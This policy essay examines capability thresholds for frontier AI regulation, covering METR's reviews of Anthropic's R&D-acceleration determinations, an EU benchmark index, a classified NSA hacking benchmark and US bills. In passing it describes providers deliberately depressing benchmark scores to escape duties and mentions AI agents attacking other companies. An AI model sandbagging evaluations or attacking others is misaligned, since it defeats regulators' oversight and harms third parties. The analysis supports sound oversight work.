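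Anthropic has always called the policy a living document, and it publishes each change. That is a reasonable way for a company to learn, and some revisions made the thresholds clearer. But Anthropic changed its thresholds at least four times in 14 months. If a legislature had copied the wording of any one version into statute, it would soon have been enforcing a definition that Anthropic had abandoned.

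### From a staff survey to a doubling

No test score settled any of Anthropic's main threshold decisions between May 2025 and November 2026. In February 2026 the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI research threshold, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that models had saturated the relevant evaluations, so the determination in that month's risk report rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

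With only sixteen answers, up to 17% of the wider staff could have held the opposite view, at 95% confidence, even if Anthropic had picked the respondents at random and all of them had agreed. METR (2026), which reviewed the report in May, also criticised the framing of the survey's questions and the coarseness of the answers. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the argument overlooked that AI might speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it.

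By August Anthropic was working with estimates of speed instead. Its public *Risk Report* (2026) described the speed-up from AI as substantial but less than a doubling. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version that METR read gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

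METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both descriptions are accurate, and the difference between 1.97 and 2 doesn't matter in practice for judging the danger. But under a fixed threshold of 2, that difference of 0.03 would determine the legal outcome, even though it is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of the estimates.

### METR's assessments and the November decision

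On 5 November METR published two documents about Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models in use on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The other document was the longer assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), this assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working for eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews, and Anthropic did not pay for it.

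METR measured progress mainly with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks. It compared the rate of progress since October 2025 with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other reasonable analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
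| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, using evidence that Anthropic redacted | About 2 times |
| Staff estimates of their own productivity, from informal polls | About 12 times, but of a different quantity |

The estimated increase depends on the baseline rate of progress. Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a time before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger. If the earlier rate had been 20% higher, the main estimate would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6. Anthropic's policy calls for a comparison with the fastest progress over at least three generations of models before AI contributed significantly, so someone also has to decide when AI's contribution became significant.

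The case for a lasting acceleration also depends on models that outsiders cannot examine. Mowshowitz notes that the released models alone could still be explained by a single jump followed by progress at the usual rate. Newer internal models made a lasting acceleration more likely. Even inside Anthropic, two measures of one internal model suggested different amounts of progress over Claude Mythos 5. It was only 1.5 points ahead on the capabilities index, or about a month of progress, but it scored 62.8% to Mythos 5's 50.3% on a test of whether it could substitute for the company's researchers.

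Early in November, Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two documents that followed. On 9 November, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports the model's test results, put the model below the threshold but called this assessment uncertain. The next day, Anthropic amended its prospectus to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the card describes one model and the prospectus describes the company's research.

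Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, wrote four days before the amended filing that the threshold already appeared to have been crossed. The policy supports that reading, because it requires only that the company observes or expects a doubling and that automation is plausibly a substantial cause. This low standard of proof suits an early warning. METR's rough guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October.

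A law could also use expectations, as SB 53 does when it counts the compute that a developer intends to use. An auditor can check intended compute against budgets and chip orders, but expected capability is the company's own forecast, and a regulator who disagreed with it would have no model to test. A law that relied on expected capability would have to specify the forecasting method or let the regulator make its own forecast from the company's data.

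Anthropic's policy does not require the company to stop training after this determination. The company plans stronger security and monitoring, and it must obtain outside review of any risk report that covers "highly capable" models and contains significant redactions. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the research threshold. Anthropic made its determination about future models and said Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, so it is unclear whether a report covering only current models would require outside review.

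Anthropic acted before it had proof in May 2025 and again in November 2026, which is evidence that companies do not always interpret thresholds in their own favour. However, its policy did not require it to give up a model or pause development in either case. Its two negative determinations, in February and August 2026, are less reassuring, because METR found the case for one inadequate and thought the other might be wrong. It is not yet known how the company would decide if crossing a threshold meant stopping work on its best model.

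The quality of METR's evidence also depended on Anthropic's cooperation. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline requests for data and redact the published report. METR did not request access to the unreleased models and received none. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could even have vetoed that review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, though they expected different terms in future.

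Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and the officer responsible for the policy, said in reply to the November assessment that many of its conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the missing details could show other laboratories how to go faster. That concern is credible, and publishing the details without restriction might well speed up the race that worries METR. A regulator could read them confidentially, but a developer contesting a legal threshold would presumably want to see how the regulator had treated its competitors.

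### What California and the EU add

SB 53 makes a developer's published framework enforceable, but a company can have more than one framework. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense in its scaling policy and addresses the definitions in laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents, including its Frontier Compliance Framework. California therefore may not be able to enforce the thresholds that outsiders debate most. A state official comparing companies would need to know whether the compliance document uses the same thresholds as the voluntary policy, and which thresholds a new version changes.

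The most detailed guidance on applying California's SB 53 is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. It presents the law as a response to a dilemma, since acting too early could entrench bad policy and waiting could leave people exposed to serious harm. Under the law, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies check their claims. Lawmakers can then draw on that evidence in later legislation.

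Singer, Ziosi and colleagues want California to build on SB 53 by strengthening its evaluation and assessment ecosystem and making sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also name the level of detail in developer frameworks as one of the choices that will shape the state's approach for years. This choice matters a great deal for fixed thresholds, because a framework that promises "appropriate testing" produces almost no evidence that a legislator could use. If a framework specifies a test, its settings and the score that would cause concern, it produces useful evidence even if the company chose a poor threshold.

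Providers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must have frameworks that divide each systemic risk into tiers and justify their criteria for accepting a risk. The frameworks must also forecast when the provider will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. dig.watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* reports that the European Commission discussed structured methods for these forecasts with the signatories and was also considering industry-wide forecasts of compute, algorithmic efficiency and data.

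Forecasts would give regulators warning, and after enough of them regulators could tell which companies forecast well. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If a company gave a 20% chance of passing a tier by December and did pass it by then, it would score (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. If it had given an 80% chance, it would score 0.04.

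But the provider defines the tier and is the first to decide whether a model has passed it. Suppose Anthropic had forecast in January whether it would cross its research threshold by the end of 2026. The answer is already yes if judged by what it expects from future models, but no if judged by Mythos 5.2. Two companies' forecasts are also hard to combine if one tier requires a doubling of progress and another a fivefold speed-up. The industry-wide forecasts avoid this problem because operations and data have common units, but they predict models' inputs better than their capabilities.

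### Evidence for a later threshold, or incompatible records

The argument for letting companies keep setting their own thresholds is that nobody else was applying them. Anthropic found that it could not use a sixfold buffer, that quick biology tests stopped being informative, and that a doubling could mean two different things. If a legislature had written any of these into law in 2023, the same problems would have emerged in court. Anthropic's own policy also requires it to publish risk reports every three to six months, which gives reviewers a dated record of its judgements to compare with what later happened.

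Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, shows how value judgements can go unnoticed in such records. When GPT-6 Astra refused a request during a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This was a cautious choice, and OpenAI disclosed it. But suppose a model solves 45 of 100 tasks, fails 35 and refuses 20. Its score is 65% if refusals count as successes, 56% if they are excluded, and 45% if they count as failures. If the legal threshold were 60%, the duty would apply only to a company that counted refusals as successes, as OpenAI did.

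Martino Lena thinks it is too optimistic to ask regulators for fixed safety standards while the technology changes so fast. Lena proposes that the EU's AI Office maintain a public list of the points at which developers have to make such choices. Companies could still choose freely but would have to record each choice under the same heading as their competitors. This would make it much easier to see why two scores differ, though it would not produce scores that a court could compare.

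The current frameworks provide better evidence about how thresholds fail than about where to set one, and they may not converge over time. Each company is invested in its own definitions, and a law that enforces whatever a company has published gives it a reason to keep the wording vague, since a precise promise is easier to break. Outside reviewers have pressed for more precision, as METR did with the staff survey, but so far they have had to work within each company's definitions.

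Regulators could learn much more from the same system without choosing a threshold yet. They could require every large developer to run one common test for each main danger, with the same settings and treatment of refusals, and to report the score alongside its own decision. A company that rewords a threshold could report under both the old and new wording for a year, so that readers don't mistake a change of definition for a change in the model. After several generations of models, legislators could compare scores across companies and check whether any score distinguishes the models that experts judged dangerous from the rest. Companies would also have a weaker commercial reason to withhold a benchmark score than the records Anthropic redacted, because a score reveals far less about how they train their models.

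## Attempts to write a measured capability into a legal rule

Two official projects have gone further than collecting scores from companies. In 2025 three researchers worked out a formula for the European Commission's science service that turns benchmark scores into a yes-or-no answer on whether a model is among the most advanced. The formula is public but has no legal force. In June 2026 President Trump ordered American agencies to build a classified hacking benchmark and set the official level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The public does not know what that level is, or even whether it is a single number.

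### How the European index works

The AI Act puts extra duties on models with high-impact capabilities, and Article 51 leaves open how to measure those capabilities. In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) noted that models which do well on one general benchmark tend to do well on others, so a single number can capture most of the differences between models. They calculated that number with principal component analysis, a standard method for condensing a table's many columns into one or two.

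They tested 33 models on four benchmarks, estimated a few missing scores from the rest, and calculated the index in three steps:

1. For each benchmark, they subtracted the average score of the 33 models from each model's score and divided the result by the spread of the scores. This put all four benchmarks on the same scale.
2. They looked for the weighted sum of the four rescaled scores that separates the models most. This sum is the first principal component.
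3. They converted the result back to ordinary scores, so that anyone can calculate the index for a new model.

In the last step, the weight of a benchmark is its share in the component, c, divided by the spread of its scores, s. For GPQA-diamond, c is about 0.50 and s about 0.153, which gives a weight of 0.50 / 0.153 = 3.27. With scores written as fractions, the whole formula is

Index = 2.60M + 3.27G + 2.30L + 1.98H − 5.25

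Here M is the model's score on MMLU-Pro, G its score on GPQA-diamond, L its score on MATH-level-5 and H its score on HumanEval.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight | Best score among the 33 models | The researchers' view in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge, with ten options per question | 2.60 | 81.3% | Possibly almost saturated |
| GPQA-diamond | Science questions that can take an expert over 30 minutes | 3.27 | 71.7% | Clearly not saturated in February |
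| MATH-level-5 | The hardest level of a set of mathematics problems | 2.30 | 95.2% | Apparently not saturated in February |
| HumanEval | Programming | 1.98 | 97.0% | Plausibly saturated by May |

A point on GPQA-diamond moves the index more than a point on HumanEval mainly because the models' GPQA scores were closer together. The weights do not mean that science matters more than programming, since all four benchmarks contribute almost equally to the component. The component accounts for 69% of the variation in the rescaled scores, so the index leaves out nearly a third of the differences between models.

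The calculation only ranks the models, so somebody has to set the threshold by naming a reference model that is just advanced enough to count. Hobbhahn and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which has an index of 0.99, but they called this choice arbitrary and left the final decision to the enforcement authority. Nine of the 33 models are at or above that threshold. If the authority instead picked o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, only two would be. The choice of reference model therefore affects the law's coverage far more than any detail of the calculation.

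Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest testing models in stages, since running every test on every model would waste money. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro would be excluded immediately, and one that does poorly on GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5 would be excluded at the next stage. Only the remaining models would take the more expensive tests, including two sets of longer software and machine learning tasks that the researchers recommend but did not use in the example formula.

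### A model near the line

Suppose a new model scores 0.70 on MMLU-Pro, 0.45 on GPQA-diamond, 0.50 on MATH-level-5 and 0.90 on HumanEval. Its index is

1.82 + 1.47 + 1.15 + 1.78 − 5.25 = 0.97

This is just below 0.99, so the model does not count as having high-impact capabilities. One more percentage point on GPQA-diamond adds 0.03 and brings the index to 1.01, above the threshold. GPQA-diamond has 198 questions, so about two more correct answers could trigger the duties to assess and mitigate systemic risks.

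The model could get those two answers right by chance. The proposed procedure averages three runs of GPQA-diamond, at a setting that makes a model's answers vary from run to run. If this model's chances of answering the questions correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the average of three runs has a standard error of √((1/6) / (3 × 198)), or 1.7 points. The model is only half a point below the threshold, so it would cross in more than a third of retests on the same questions.

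Rounding also affects the index. With the weights as printed, GPT-4o's own scores give 0.98, below the threshold that GPT-4o defines. A regulator could fix this by printing more decimals, but a statute would have to specify the calculation to that level of detail.

Hobbhahn and colleagues tested how stable the ranking is by adding random errors, typically of 5 percentage points, to the scores. They compared the new order with the old one using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. Tau was 0.913, which means that 23 of the 528 possible pairs of models swapped places. That is good agreement for a ranking, but errors of this size are more worrying near a legal line, because they typically move the index by about 0.26 and four models besides GPT-4o are within that distance of the line.

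The index and the compute presumption also give different results for some models. Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8×10^25 FLOP to train, well above the European threshold, but its index is only 0.52. Qwen2.5-72B took 7.9×10^24 FLOP, below the threshold, and its index is 1.11. If the aim is to find the most capable models, the index probably sorts these two better, but it can be calculated only after training.

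### Weak points in the measurements

DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest reasoning models of early 2025, came third from last with an index of −2.66 after repeatedly running out of tokens before it could submit an answer. Hobbhahn and colleagues knew about this, called their table a proof of concept with many known failures, and said that a real version would have to be much more rigorous. Still, a provider could deliberately produce the same result by tightly limiting a model's output, and the extra duties would then not apply to that model.

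Another suspect entry lists Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, at 73.3% on MATH-level-5, slightly ahead of o1-preview, but at 8.3% on MMLU-Pro. This is almost certainly an error or a bad estimate of a missing score. Such entries affect the placement of other models too, because the averages and spreads used to calculate the weights come from the same table. A regulator would therefore need to audit the scores of every model in the table, including old ones that the law does not cover.

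To prevent cheating, Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid providers from training a model on the test questions, whether to raise or lower its score. If the regulator got a substantially better score with the methods a provider claimed to have used, the regulator's score would count. They also expect providers to avoid low scores to protect their reputations. This argument is convincing for a model far above the threshold, whose provider would have to give up many points to fall below it. It is weaker for a model just above the threshold, since hardly any customer would notice two more wrong answers on GPQA-diamond.

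Saturation is a bigger problem. Under the study's rule, a benchmark is saturated when the three best models all score within one percentage point of the maximum. By that rule HumanEval was not yet saturated in the researchers' data, where the top three models scored between 94% and 97%, but the researchers thought it plausible that the test no longer separated the best models. Some benchmarks contain mislabelled questions that keep even an excellent model below 99%. The study's proposal would let the regulator lower the maximum used for such a benchmark. Without that discretion, a test that no longer separates the best models could stay in the index for years.

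All four tests in the formula are probably of little use now for comparing frontier models. Models have saturated the hardest tier of FrontierMath, so MATH-level-5, which is much easier, can hardly rank them. The index has a maximum of 4.90, for perfect scores on every test, and OpenAI's o3-mini had already reached 3.11 in early 2025. Today's best models would cluster near the maximum. The formula could still separate them from a model at GPT-4o's level, but it could not support a threshold that separates them from each other, and the AI Act's definition requires a comparison with the most advanced models.

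### A threshold that expires every six months

Hobbhahn and colleagues anticipated this and recommended revising the benchmarks, the threshold and the test instructions every six months. GPT-4o was their example of a reference model as of February 2025, but by July they considered o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 more realistic. Their proposal is therefore a procedure for setting thresholds, not a fixed legal capability threshold. It fits the Act's relative definition but would be a poor way to regulate a specific danger, because the danger does not shrink when a better model appears.

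Half a year is also short for EU lawmaking. The Commission can add benchmarks by delegated act, but Parliament and the Council then have three months to object and can extend that period by another three. If the Commission adopted an index in January 2027, it could take effect in April at the earliest, and its numbers would be due for replacement in July. The Commission would do better to put the method in the delegated act and publish the current weights and threshold separately, if EU law allows it to set those through a technical update.

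The proposal comes closest to meeting the condition that laboratories' results agree. It fixes the prompt style, the randomness setting and the number of runs, and it suggests that the regulator supply ready-made code. It does not link scores to harm, because the index measures general ability and the Act's definition requires nothing more. It also does not set an upper bound on what a model can do. Hobbhahn and colleagues write that they need only relative differences between models, so testers do not have to get the best possible performance. The proposal relies on scheduled replacement instead of a long-lasting test. Because it does not try to meet these other conditions, the Commission could adopt a version of the index without waiting for any scientific advance, though it would need to choose fresh benchmarks first.

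The index could be useful sooner in individual designations. The Commission can already put a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP in the systemic-risk class because of its capabilities. For a model like Qwen2.5-72B, a high index would be one piece of evidence alongside the number of users and the other criteria in Annex XIII. An error of a few hundredths would matter much less, because no duty would depend on the index alone. The provider could contest the Commission's reasoning, and the published reasons would give other providers some idea of what level of capability counts. The Commission can make such designations before any of the four conditions is fully met, but they give developers much less warning than a fixed threshold would.

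### A classified line for hacking

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability. The order (The White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*) gave a group of agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking advanced cyber capabilities and to determine the threshold for a covered frontier model. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects military networks, decides which models meet the threshold. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that this gives the final decision to an intelligence agency instead of a civilian body such as NIST.

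The order also required the agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model in development would be covered. If it would, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. These organisations get the model early, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Thirty days is about the time METR allowed for its evaluation protocol. The order expressly rules out using this section to create mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

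The White House met its deadline. An official told reporters on 3 August that the framework was complete, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), and staff went through it with selected companies the next day. Ten weeks later it was still unpublished, as Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted in October. What outsiders know comes mostly from people who attended the meetings:

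| Question | What is known |
|---|---|
| Which models are covered? | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose a national security risk. Attendees heard no clear definition of either term |
| Are open models covered? | No, though officials were considering it |
| When does the government test? | Shortly before release. Officials asked for models as close to final as possible |
| Who reviews the model? | Officials from several agencies |
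| What happens during the review? | The model stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and employees have limited access to it |
| What score makes a model covered? | Secret. Developers and researchers learn it "as appropriate" |

Most of these details come from Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on the day of the meeting. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reported the possible extension to open models. Because open models are exempt, coverage does not depend on capability alone. If a closed model and an open one get the same hacking score, only the closed one can be covered, even though the developer of an open model cannot withdraw it once people have downloaded it.

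Some companies seem unsure how the definition works in practice. At the August meeting, officials did not let attendees copy or photograph the document. In another *Scoop* (2026), published in September, a source told Axios that the definition amounted to the government telling companies "you know what I mean", which sounds much vaguer than a benchmark with a threshold. Both accounts could be accurate if developers are expected to recognise a likely candidate themselves and the NSA then applies its secret test.

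It is also unclear how much testing has been done under the framework. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency wanted access to all the models and was talking to the leading companies. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) found that his remarks did not establish that the programme was fully operating or that any company had handed over a model.

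### How voluntary the framework is

The government's strongest intervention of the summer did not use the new threshold. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them off the market. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. It released the model widely in July after officials agreed. The agencies had until 1 August to finish the benchmark. The administration did not need a public threshold for either intervention, and may not have used any threshold.

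*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress), also by Conner, argues that these events made the framework voluntary in name only, since every developer had seen what happened to Anthropic. The Center for American Progress is on the left, but critics on the right agree. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary than anything under President Biden. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, made the narrower point in Breaking Defense (2026) that a developer can decline to take part but cannot stop the NSA from labelling its model as covered.

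Submitting a model under the order is legally voluntary. As Just Security explains, the president could not have made licensing compulsory without authority from Congress, which the order does not invoke, and courts would probably have blocked an attempt. But the export controls show that officials have other powers. A developer that refuses to submit a model has to consider how the government might use those powers, and a classified finding that the model is dangerous could well influence the government's decision. A false alarm that leads to a 30-day review delays a developer by a month, but the developer could lose the product if the false alarm leads to export controls. The accuracy the test needs therefore depends more on what officials do with the result than on the order's text.

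### The argument over secrecy

There are good reasons to classify the benchmark itself. Its questions could leak into training data, a hacking benchmark contains working attacks, and the choice of tasks could reveal which weaknesses the NSA knows about or fears most. Even critics accept part of this. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* grants that some technical detail should stay classified, and Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) suggests the secrecy may be partly unavoidable.

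These reasons don't apply to the rest of the framework. Publishing the rules on who reviews a model or how a company can object would not help anyone train a model to cheat. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. The official who spoke to Axios gave the administration's main public defence, which was that unclassified information does not have to be broadcast to everyone. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" in a post quoted in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). He objected to governing such an important technology by rules that were both secret and voluntary.

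The most serious problem with secrecy in a legal threshold is that outsiders cannot find mistakes. The NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes putting an independent assessor in between, chosen from government-funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres have secure buildings, cleared staff and no financial dependence on AI companies. If two of them ran the classified tests separately and got similar scores, the government could publish how closely the scores agreed without revealing any of the tasks. This would be a real improvement at modest cost, although it would take up some of the 30 days.

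Secrecy also keeps developers from knowing their duties in advance. Tech Policy Press suggests pairing the classified tests with a public screen based on compute or capability, so that a developer at least knows whether the government will review its model. A company could then plan for a review, though it wouldn't know which scores would count against it.

The review's late timing leaves another gap, because companies use their strongest models internally long before release. Nolan notes that an unreleased model played a part in the OpenAI agents' attacks on other companies. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, would use the classified benchmark to require disclosure of any system at or above the state-of-the-art level, whatever its stage of development. The threshold would then serve as an early warning. Compliance would also become compulsory, so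 Congress would presumably have to pass a law.

The order shows that a government can produce some kind of capability threshold in 60 days if it does not need outside agreement, whereas CEN and CENELEC took 38 months over a quality management standard that contains no threshold. Hacking was the sensible place to start because tests in that field come closest to the real activity. The NSA can replace its benchmark as often as it likes, which mostly addresses the condition that a test outlast the time needed to amend the law. The agency presumably also knows more about attacking computers than most private evaluators, which should help with elicitation. But the order leaves the other three conditions to the agency's judgement, which outsiders cannot check.

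### Bills in Congress

The most developed federal bill goes back to using training compute as its threshold. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations and add duties according to the size of the developer. A large developer has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and has revenues above $50 million. For a very large developer, those thresholds rise to $10 billion and $5 billion.

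The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let developers choose their own capability thresholds, as in California, but would also require every very large developer to hire licensed private verifiers. An organisation applying for a licence would have to tell the government which benchmarks and methods it proposes to use and how it will keep them up to date. The government could revoke the licence if technology made those methods obsolete. This is a clever way to deal with saturation, because replacing a test would not require a new law or regulation. But two verifiers could use different benchmarks and reach different conclusions about similar models, so the bill does little to make results comparable unless the government's minimum requirements do so.

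The verifiers would judge whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as a level that the model's expected benefits outweigh. No test score can settle this, because a verifier would need to estimate the chance and size of a catastrophe, estimate the benefits, and find a way to compare deaths with economic gains. Two honest verifiers could easily disagree even if they had identical evaluation results.

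The bill's strongest power also depends on judgement. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development or use after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the government would bear the burden of proof. This process would be slower than the June export controls and more open to challenge, and it would give the developer a written reason to contest. Requiring the government to justify each order also avoids the need for a fixed score. The risk is that evaluators suspect a dangerous ability but cannot show that the danger is imminent.

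The bill would have the government review its compute threshold at least every two years, taking account of gains in efficiency, but would only let the government raise it. This is a flaw because efficiency gains reduce the compute needed to reach a particular ability, which is a reason to lower a threshold meant to catch that ability. If efficiency triples each year, the compute needed could fall below 10^26 before the first review is due. Congress could fix this by deleting the restriction on lowering the threshold.

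Other proposals leave even less room for updates based on measured capability:

| Proposal | What triggers coverage | Who measures capability | How the trigger can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| European index | Score on a set of benchmarks | Providers, with checks by the regulator | Revision every six months |
| Executive Order 14409 | Classified hacking benchmark | NSA and other agencies | The agencies maintain it in secret |
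| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 operations, plus size of developer | Developers and licensed verifiers | The government can raise it by regulation |
| Bill of 2025 on advanced AI | 10^26 operations | A federal evaluation programme | The Secretary of Energy proposes a new definition and Congress must approve it |

The last row comes from Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The Great American AI Act, a 2026 draft, includes a voluntary federal testing programme and a revenue threshold for frontier developers, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It would also suspend state laws on AI model development for three years.

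None of these bills could produce a capability threshold soon. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then must be reintroduced. If the next Congress enacted the FRONTIER Act unchanged in mid-2027, the rules on licensing verifiers would be due around the end of that year, and developers would have to publish their frameworks by mid-2028. It would then take several generations of models to compare the verifiers' benchmarks with what the models turned out to do. A common numerical threshold based on that experience seems unlikely before 2030.

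Congress could instead order an agency to define the threshold by a certain date, but the agency might not produce a usable one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a marked-up proposal for a federal framework, includes comments that the proposal relies on measurements that do not exist. There are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control or even help with weapons, and the proposal leaves CAISI to develop them with the companies it would measure. The comments include a comparison with a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after Congress passed it. An agency would probably need longer to define a dangerous level of biological ability, because that takes laboratory trials and defining an incident does not.
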